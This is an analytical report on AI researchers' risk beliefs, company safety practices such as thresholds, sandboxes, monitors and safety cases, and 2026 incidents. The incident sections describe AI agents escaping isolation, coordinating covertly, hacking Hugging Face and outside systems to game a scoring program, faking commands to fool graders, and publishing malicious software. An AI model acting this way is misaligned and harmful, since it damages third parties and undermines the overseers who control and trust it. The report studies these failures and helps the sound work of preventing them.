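In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers what people who worried about AI had misunderstood, and 74 answered. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, sorted the answers into groups and thought three of them expressed a single view. On this view, AI looks impressive in the few examples people see, but those are a large share of what it can do. It often fails when the task changes slightly, and it needs very well-specified problems. Nobody knows how to make it general, and even building an AI that could live successfully as a rat seems wildly ambitious. Other respondents disagreed with the worriers about unemployment or about AI ruling over people.

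Grace took the technical criticism seriously and concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. She also suspected that the two sides were misunderstanding each other. Many AI researchers assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so they think anyone worried about AI expects it to become dangerous soon. The technical criticism described the systems of 2016 well but fits today's language models badly, because they handle loosely worded requests on almost any subject.

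Researchers still often attribute the worry to ignorance. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came almost entirely or to a large extent from misunderstandings of AI research. But "people's concerns" covers newspaper stories about killer robots as well as Russell's arguments, and a researcher can dismiss the stories and agree with Russell. Similarly, in Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. In the same survey, 42% thought AGI too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

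Field suspected that some of this scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The survey's terms included instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate ones. Staying switched on is an example, because a robot that is off cannot do anything. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of the term, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. For scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors, the corresponding figures were 23% and 58%.

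Respondents who knew these terms worried slightly more. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Some of this correlation may arise because worried people read more about safety. Some of it probably also comes from the ten safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms and worry about the risks as part of their job. Giving respondents a short text on AI safety produced no clear change in their opinions, which is another reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains most of the disagreement.

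### Giving extinction a 5% chance and opposing a halt

The 5% and the 70% come from different surveys, so nobody knows how many people hold both views. But in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and only 35% wanted slower progress, so roughly a quarter or more must have given it that chance without wanting to slow down.

Five percent of everyone alive is 400 million people, so "5% is small" is a poor reason to oppose a halt. But a high risk doesn't justify a halt by itself, because delay can also lead to deaths.

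Someone who expects strong AI to end all deaths, and who counts only people now alive, could consistently oppose a five-year halt that they think would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. In expectation, the halt would save 1% of people now alive, but about 3.6% would die while waiting for strong AI. If the same person thinks a three-year halt would cut the risk from 5% to 1%, opposing it makes no sense, because it would save 4% in expectation and about 2.2% would die waiting. AAAI asked about a halt with no end date, which could easily last longer than the roughly seven years this person could accept at most.

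Other beliefs can make the position consistent too. Somebody might think the danger comes mainly from governments misusing AI, and that a pause in research would postpone this without making it less likely. Or they might think a halt would stop only careful researchers. Saying that a halt is unenforceable isn't enough, because a halt that everybody ignored would do very little harm. The halt has to do harm by stopping some people and not others.

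The position is hardest to defend for someone who cares about future generations and thinks a halt would hold. If 100 billion future people count too, even the five-year halt that cuts the risk from 5% to 4% does more than three times as much good as harm.

### Academic authors and company staff

Most of these surveys reached people who publish papers, many of whom have never worked on a frontier model. Only 19% of AAAI's respondents gave corporate research as their main affiliation. Field's survey had 18 respondents from industry, who were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but "industry" also covers jobs such as building fraud detection for a bank.

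GovAI surveyed leading experts from universities, civil society and companies trying to build AGI. Its *New Survey* (2023) reports that 51 of the 92 experts contacted replied (55%). *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports that 98% of respondents agreed that AGI companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it and let third parties audit it. GovAI chose people for their expertise in safety and governance, so their agreement is weak evidence of what ordinary engineers at these companies think.

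More recent evidence from inside the companies comes from people who chose to speak. The 1,171 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* don't show how many colleagues read the statement and disagreed. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Nanda and Christiano both work on safety, and colleagues who work on making models faster may see the risk differently.

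It is hard to guess which way company staff as a whole would differ from academics. Staff use models months before anyone outside does, so they may notice danger earlier. But they also earn a great deal from those models, and people who find the work indefensible tend to leave or never apply. An anonymous survey that put AAAI's question about a halt to a random sample of frontier company staff would be more useful than another thousand replies from conference authors.

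## What would careful practice consist of, and has the field kept to it?

Researchers who prefer safeguards to a halt have had many chances to adopt them. Since 2019 practitioners have withheld models, written impact statements, set thresholds for stopping and, at OpenAI, twice interrupted training. The less demanding practices have mostly survived in weaker forms, while the more demanding ones have a mixed record. OpenAI's interruptions in 2026 were expensive but short, and several companies have weakened or dropped their promises to stop.

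### Holding back a model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any piece of text, but published only a small version of it. The company worried that people would use the full model to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Releasing a model in stages gives other people time to study a weak version and prepare for a strong one. This mostly hinders outside researchers, who cannot check results on a model they don't have. Some of them accused OpenAI of using safety to get publicity.

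The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model achieved little. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of it, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless, so nobody learned whether a staged release would work for a dangerous model.

OpenAI kept its next model, GPT-3, on its own servers and sold access to it. This lets a company cut off people who misuse the model, but it also protects the company's income, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the secrecy is caution. Others were less restrictive. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted it publicly online. Meta let nearly everyone download the next version that July. By August 2025 OpenAI itself had published two open models far stronger than GPT-2.

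Open models help safety researchers outside the companies, who can look inside them and retrain them. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, and holding one back works only while everyone else able to build it does the same, which lasted about six months for GPT-2.

### Writing down the possible harm

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of broader impact, covering its ethical aspects and possible effects on society. An author who has to describe how someone could misuse a method may notice a danger they had missed, and reviewers can then ask about it. Writing the statement takes an hour or two. Researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

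The statement comes too late to change much. By the time authors write it, they have finished the research, the deadline is close, and they want reviewers to like the paper. In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist that includes a question about negative effects, and authors may answer "no" if they explain why. The conference still asks authors to consider the consequences, but there is little sign that this has led many researchers to abandon a project.

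### Choosing topics that help safety

A researcher can act earlier by picking a different project. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes that safety researchers should aim to improve safety *relative to* general capability. Suppose a new training method makes a model refuse more dangerous requests. The researcher should also check whether it makes the model better at mathematics and programming. If all of these improve together, the project has probably just produced a more capable model.

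This test is harder to pass than it sounds. Ren and colleagues, in *Safetywashing* (2024), found that scores on many popular safety tests correlate closely with general capability, so a company could present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Good intentions don't guarantee passing either, since training on human preferences began as safety work and then made chatbots popular. Tools for detecting when a model is deceiving its users are probably a better choice, because they help overseers more than they improve the model.

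Specializing in safety means a career in a smaller field with fewer jobs, and most researchers have not chosen it. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI papers concerned safety, although most researchers surveyed want such work to have higher priority.

### Refusing to work on the largest models

Scaling means training a bigger model on more data with more computing power, and it accounts for much of the progress since GPT-2. Around 2022 some writers on an internet forum proposed that researchers disapprove of groups that scale up massively with little regard for safety. Anyone who accepted this norm would decline jobs on the largest models and think less of colleagues who took them. Supporters argued that changing the culture of a small field takes fewer resources than lobbying governments and can happen faster.

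The main reply was that companies buy hundreds of thousands of chips because customers want what large models can do, and that disapproval from colleagues does not reduce that demand. One critic argued that if Google closed its AI laboratories, Meta would take over the work, and if Meta stopped, somebody else would. A supporter answered that companies would be short of staff if even 10% of researchers refused, and made what they called a wild guess that refusal by 20% of researchers at the major companies might delay strong AI by five years.

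That guess looks too optimistic. Suppose again that equally productive researchers are ten years from strong AI. If 20% refuse and nobody replaces them, it arrives two and a half years later. If replacements make up 90% of the loss, the delay is about two and a half months. A five-year delay would require a third of the researchers to refuse and nobody to replace them.

The field never adopted the norm. Most researchers surveyed did not want slower progress, and few people criticize colleagues for doing something they don't object to.

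### Thresholds for stopping

A company can decide in advance what would make it stop, rather than rely on individuals to refuse. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* set out this idea in 2023. A company names levels of risk before it reaches them, commits to particular safeguards at each level, and prepares to pause if those safeguards are not ready. Managers then don't have to settle the question when they already have a finished model and a release date. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed conditions for halting development among the features they share.

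The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. If a model reaches "High" in an area such as cyberattack, the company will not release it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the company must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders advises top management, which can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The people who judge whether the company has to stop would therefore lose money if it did.

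Thresholds are only as reliable as the tests used to apply them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company suspended its staff's limited access to a model built for long tasks, because the model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. People found these failures by using the model and watching it.

Companies can also change the thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that outside reviewers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. Anthropic promised in its first policy, in September 2023, to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The February 2026 version no longer commits Anthropic to pausing alone. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets the company relax its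 requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Some revision of thresholds is reasonable, because people who set them in 2023 were guessing about systems that did not exist yet. But a threshold does not constrain a company that redefines it when a model is about to reach it. Outsiders could more easily tell the two cases apart if companies fixed the threshold before testing each model and published any later change with the test results.

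Some careful practices that were once voluntary are now required by law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 covers duties under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act.

### Isolation, halts and safety cases

Thresholds concern what a model is able to do. Three further practices concern what happens while a company is training or testing it.

Isolation means running the model in a closed environment, often called a sandbox, where it cannot reach the internet or the company's other systems. Isolation matters most during training, when nobody yet knows how the model will behave. It takes a lot of engineering and deprives researchers of convenient tools. A halt procedure lets staff or an automatic monitor stop a running model quickly.

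A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases. A threshold lets work continue unless a test finds danger, whereas a safety case requires somebody to show that continuing is safe enough before work goes on. Writing the argument takes time, and the delay to the work can be a far greater drawback.

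### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Two events led to OpenAI's first pause, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In July, some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattack.

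On 18 August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model tries things and is rewarded for success. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Many jobs involving Astra also stayed on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments. Other training continued, including some of Astra's.

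Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and reported that the framework had committed the company to pausing at Critical. OpenAI acted when it thought Astra *might* be Critical, which is how a threshold should work, but it continued some of the model's training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, had Critical ratings for cybersecurity in November. In practice, then, OpenAI responds to a Critical rating by adding safeguards and continuing, which the framework allows.

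OpenAI substantially strengthened its safeguards, tightening isolation and extending monitoring to many previously unmonitored runs. Detectors now check the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step, and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert staff, who should stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The monitors are limited because they rely partly on a model's written reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that such reasoning does not always reveal a model's motives.

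Anthropic, by contrast, had said four days earlier that its most capable models would need no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right about their own models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable standard, and the time needed depends on how ready the company already is. But each company was the main judge of its own readiness.

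### The pause in September 2026

The new arrangements failed about a month later. On 20 September OpenAI was training an agent to answer research questions using an offline copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches website names to network addresses, and used it to send questions to a chatbot on the real internet.

The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand. If the August rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

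OpenAI had a safety case for this run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that the case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Writing the assumption down helped, because once it proved false, it was hard to argue that the rest of the case still stood. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, along with nearly all use of them with tools. It also abandoned the run and planned to restart that model's training from the beginning.

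Work resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI closed the gap and added two independent layers of blocking. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposed that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The company treated full safety cases like those used in aviation as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

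OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, describes the resulting system, in which a model and its safeguards must pass one review before the model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the document, explains the new halt procedure, in which a central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop too. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments, and does not say that those environments are impossible to breach.

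### Who could check?

After the July break-in, the security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI's investigation, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports. But the public has mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the pauses. The Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee can see more, but both belong to the organisation they check.

Even the length of the second pause is uncertain. OpenAI's November account dates it from 20 September, which would make it eleven days long. But according to the earlier report, the company first stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause everything else, and Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, put that decision on 25 September. Most of OpenAI's frontier training may therefore have stopped for only about six days. Outsiders can see when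 a company releases a model, but they can't see whether a training run is under way.

Governments could in principle check companies' practices. Axios reported in August that American companies were going through a voluntary federal review whose details nobody had published. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that agents had escaped their test environments in at least 80 incidents, and asked a court to order safeguards. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records, but usually long after the training run.

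### Rules for the model's own behaviour

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its models. THE Journal, a technology magazine for educators, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, worked around a restriction to answer a question.

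Models that follow the rule would give up more often, which customers may dislike. Nobody knows yet whether Microsoft will accept that, because it had not used the draft in training and expects a revised version to guide development only from 2027. Writing the rule is also much easier than training a model to follow it under pressure.

### Safety culture

Every practice here relies on people who want it to work. Safety culture consists of the shared habits that lead staff to look for danger, report it and stop work because of it. The term became common in the nuclear industry after Chernobyl. David Manheim, who studies policy on large-scale risks, warned in *Safety culture for AI is important* that other measures become box-ticking without such a culture.

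OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a good example of how that can happen. A team that cares about safety will stop the run when it can't explain an alert, but a team that mainly cares about finishing the run will look for a reason to call the alert false, and will usually find one. Both teams fill in the same form, so an auditor who reads only the forms can't tell them apart, and adding a second form makes little difference.

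Manheim expects such a culture to be hard to build in AI. It developed over decades in aviation and nuclear power, largely in response to accidents. An accident gives everyone in an industry a shared, vivid example and makes it respectable to delay a project. Regulators then turn its lessons into training and procedures. Before an accident, an employee who stops a run definitely sets colleagues back and can rarely prove that it would have caused harm. AI developers also come from a software industry in which releasing a faulty product and fixing it later is normal and usually cheap.

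A field can become more cautious without a disaster. Molecular biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974 before anyone had been hurt. Near misses can also prompt caution if people report them. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", and any employee can now propose that the company make an incident public, although the Safety Advisory Group decides if people disagree. The rule itself will be weaker evidence about the company's culture than whether employees use it when disclosure would embarrass the company.

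### How far has voluntary practice held?

In July, a panel of experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent comparison of this kind. The institute chose the measures and campaigns for a halt to the race towards superintelligence, so it is sensible to make some allowance for its views. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves. The scores are more useful for ranking companies than for deciding whether a C is good enough.

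| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Preparation for existential risks | D+ | D+ | D |

The other six companies all failed on existential risks. Even the leaders do better at publishing information, which takes fairly little effort, than at preparing for the worst outcomes. Stanford HAI, which does not campaign, reached a compatible conclusion about the industry in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), finding that work on responsible AI was growing but not keeping up with deployment.

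The index came out just before OpenAI's pauses, which are the best evidence that a company will keep a costly promise. OpenAI's August statement refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the company later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These decisions are evidence against the view that companies never stop for safety.

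Companies have been worse at keeping promises about the more distant future. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had then secured, over four years, to learning how to control AI much smarter than people. Less than a year later it disbanded the team responsible, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said it had struggled to get computing power. Companies have also weakened promises to pause that they made in years when nobody expected to need them soon.

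Companies have been most willing to pause soon after an alarming incident or test result, and when they could choose when to resume. Both of OpenAI's pauses happened under those conditions. It would be much harder to keep a finished and profitable model off the market for many months because of a limit set years earlier. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to that, but OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

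## Do concrete near-term failure scenarios change minds or practice?

For well over a decade before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, people who wanted more caution described ways AI systems might fail. Their scenarios seem to have mostly affected what people discuss and choose to work on. Companies changed how they train and test models mainly after real failures.

### What one sceptic asked to see

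The engineer who would not think about AI risk until he saw a current design go wrong in a simulated world explained in 2017 how such a test might work. The experimenters would leave tempting ways out of the simulation, unrelated to the AI's task, and see whether the AI took them instead of asking for clarification. Others would have to be able to repeat the result.

Much of the theory available at the time concerned idealised agents, so it could not meet this demand. The best-known example is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. Theorists had argued that such an agent would seize control of its own reward signal if it could. The engineer replied that their proofs depended on AIXI's design, which nobody could build at a useful scale. He expected real systems to be collections of special-purpose shortcuts that might behave more like a child learning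 by trial and error. He also thought that pursuing the wrong reward was just a bug, of the kind his team dealt with all the time, and nobody had shown him an AI that worked against the people in charge of it.

This complaint was fair. A proof that assumes unlimited computing power may show that a goal is dangerous in principle, but an engineer can't learn from it whether a trained network will ever pursue that goal, or which check would catch it.

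More concrete evidence can come from a written scenario, a laboratory demonstration or a report of a real incident. A scenario can cover systems that don't exist yet, but its author may be wrong. A demonstration shows that a real system can fail, although the experimenters chose the conditions. An incident report describes a failure that nobody arranged, but it covers a single case, and the company responsible often writes it.

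### From cleaning robots to "AI 2027"

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had six authors, including Amodei and Steinhardt, who had objected to Yudkowsky's smiling-faces example three years earlier. The paper left out superintelligence and used the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody had told it that vases matter, or switch off its camera so that it never saw any mess. Switching off the camera is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. The paper proposed experiments on each problem that a student could start right away.

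Demonstrations soon followed. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it circled, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The next year DeepMind published a set of small grid worlds, one of them with an off switch, in which two standard learning agents failed to behave safely. These experiments met much of the engineer's demand, although the boat-racing agent wasn't working against anyone.

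Paul Christiano's essay "What Failure Looks Like" (2019) describes failures with much larger stakes. In the first half, society hands more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever people can measure, such as reported crime instead of actual crime, and gradually loses the ability to change course. In the second half, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, behave well while they are weak, and fail together during a crisis. The essay helped readers picture a catastrophe without a sudden leap to superintelligence. But it names no particular system and gives no date, so a practitioner can't easily check it or turn it into a test.

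*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, tells a story month by month, with figures. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that many people predicted some sort of AI takeover without working out what it would look like, and that a concrete story gives others something to disagree with. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had tried this before in "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) called its predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay appeared, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and he left in 2024.

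### How "AI 2027" has done so far

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company focused on AI that can speed up AI research. In 2025 its agents are unreliable assistants but useful programmers. By early 2026 the company improves its algorithms 50% faster with the agents than it would without them. China merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026 and steals OpenBrain's best model early in 2027. During that year OpenBrain's models take over coding and then research, and by December they far exceed people at every intellectual task. Staff find signs that a model is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

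The authors wrote an ending for each result. If the company races on, AI systems that nobody controls come to run the economy and kill nearly everyone in 2030. If it slows down, it switches to a safer design and, with some luck, people stay in charge. Lifland said the authors had trouble finding a happy ending that seemed realistic and didn't depend on solving the safety problem within a few months.

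| Period | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Personal assistants disappoint, while coding agents start to change programming | Largely as described, but the best score on a standard coding test was 74.5% instead of 85% |
| Late 2025 | The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead, and its model is a good hacker because it learned to code | The lead was two months at most; Anthropic reported a strong hacking model of this kind in April 2026 |
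| Early 2026 | AI automates much of coding and speeds up research | Coding went much as described, but research sped up less |
| Mid-2026 | China merges its AI projects around one giant site | No sign of a merger |
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon quietly gives the leading company more work | The Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic in 2025, then tried to blacklist it in February 2026 |
| January 2027 | A model could escape, copy itself and survive if it tried | OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026, without showing that they could survive on their own |

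*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later raised this to between 70% and 90%. If progress continues at 75% of that pace, then by about mid-2027 the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than lose AI help with coding.

The authors graded their own predictions, but outsiders have reached similar results. In April, *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track and four as behind, with the other 22 still emerging or not yet testable. FutureSearch's forecasters had found the story far-fetched in 2025, but in *AI 2027 Update* (2026) they thought many details "scarily close" to reality and moved their own date for superhuman programmers from 2032 to 2031. Because a year had also passed, that date was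 now five years away instead of seven. By November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

The scenario's predictions have been most accurate about what AI systems can do, where its authors mostly extended existing trends, and least accurate about politics. In the story, the public learns about the danger from a leak, whereas in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published reports on their own models' break-ins. The ending remains untested, and a correct forecast about coding agents is very weak evidence that later systems will kill anyone. The authors also warned that their forecast was much less certain after 2026.

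Lifland thought many readers had become more open to fast progress, and said the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. But he was disappointed that few people wrote good alternative scenarios, although the authors had offered thousands of dollars in prizes.

At least one sceptical practitioner replied to the scenario in detail. *State of play of AI progress*, an article in a machine learning researcher's newsletter, Interconnects, called the predicted speedup "very unlikely". It argued that research depends on good data, intuition and luck as well as fast coding, and that test scores rise quickly partly because companies train for the tests. The speedup has fallen well short of the scenario's numerical forecasts, although by July 2026 the companies thought they might be close to automating AI research. The newsletter's author remained unconvinced, but he identified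 the assumption he rejected, which is a big improvement on the researchers who told Muehlhauser that AI was 300 years away without ever having looked into it.

### A scenario for next week's test

"AI 2027" is far too broad for a team deciding how to run an experiment. A one-page scenario can be enough if it covers the eight points below. The example for each point comes from the July 2026 case, based mostly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

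| Part of the scenario | The July 2026 case |
|---|---|
| System | An unreleased research model running as many separate agents, with the GPT-5.6 Sol model in a smaller role |
| Access | Closed test environments that shared a service for installing software |
| Objective | A high score on a very difficult test of hacking skill |
| First error | Training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by forbidden or unintended means |
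| Barrier | Isolation from the internet and from one another; OpenAI's monitors did not cover these tests |
| Harm | Agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained login details and copied private code |
| Warning sign | In late May a team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| Precaution | Monitor every such test, teach agents to stop when a task is impossible, and decide who must halt a run |

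Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another and began to work together, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among these 198. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) thought the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers. Investigators later found that the agents could already work out the answers but expected the scoring program to check their method, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the program. OpenAI's scoring program didn't check the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

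The warning sign and the precaution are probably the most useful parts of the page. Researchers had known about reward hacking for at least ten years. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* noted that METR had published a report that May documenting 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, including some escapes from test environments. But when an alert came on 27 June, the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. In early July engineers rebuilt the shared service after an outage and wiped the message board without realising how much it mattered. The agents had a new one by 8 July. Someone writing the page in June could have instructed staff to stop every test on that service as soon as any agent reached the internet, without having to foresee that Hugging Face would be involved.

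A written scenario would probably have missed the scale of the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found one another, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she had got wrong before she helped investigate the attack for METR and Redwood Research. She had assumed that a few agents broke out separately, or that OpenAI had set them up to work as a team.

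The incident meets much of the engineer's challenge. The agents used a current design, nobody had arranged for them to fail, and they looked for a way out instead of reporting that they were stuck. In about 7% of the records the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another, to test ways of fooling the scoring program, which is close to an AI working against its overseers.

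The incident is weak evidence about everyday use of chatbots. OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had switched off the usual safeguards. In a later test, the ordinary ChatGPT set-up made attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times less likely. Some agents in July also refused to take part. But nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, and some of them noted in their reasoning that they probably had no permission.

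The outside investigation was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the two nonprofits to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and June, and most of the following week, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own systems.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described break-ins by its Claude models and encouraged other companies to search their records. Anthropic found a fourth case in August, then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. All four cases happened during hacking tests from the same outside firm. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given it access.

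In July Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. In its September assessment Anthropic withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too much on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. It now identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

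In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library that programmers use, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it was given. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

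Anthropic then recreated parts of the incidents in the laboratory. In one test Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. This is close to the repeatable experiment that the engineer wanted, and Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 record for others to study. But the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows whether they would do the same on the real internet. AI systems may now be capable enough to recognise a toy world, whereas the difficulty in 2017 was that they were too weak to fail in interesting ways in one.

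Anthropic's incidents were milder than OpenAI's in some respects, since each run involved a single agent that kept to its assigned task and did not hide what it had done. But correcting the set-up would not stop the models from acting recklessly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

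### What the incidents changed

The incidents clearly changed some practices. Anthropic cited OpenAI's disclosure when it reported its own cases. OpenAI extended its monitors to the kind of test that had gone wrong and began rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. Anthropic added a test with no permitted solution and set new requirements for outside firms. Each change matches a particular fault, and the companies gave the incidents as their reason, so it is hard to think of another explanation. The changes did not prevent the next escape at OpenAI, in September.

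Outsiders also responded. METR called for independent investigations of such incidents, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena.

The effect on calls for pacing is much harder to establish. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) appeared about a week after OpenAI's disclosure and presented the employees' letter as following it. Altman said that the break-in raised long-term questions and that companies might have to pace development. According to Axios, he also described the break-in as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

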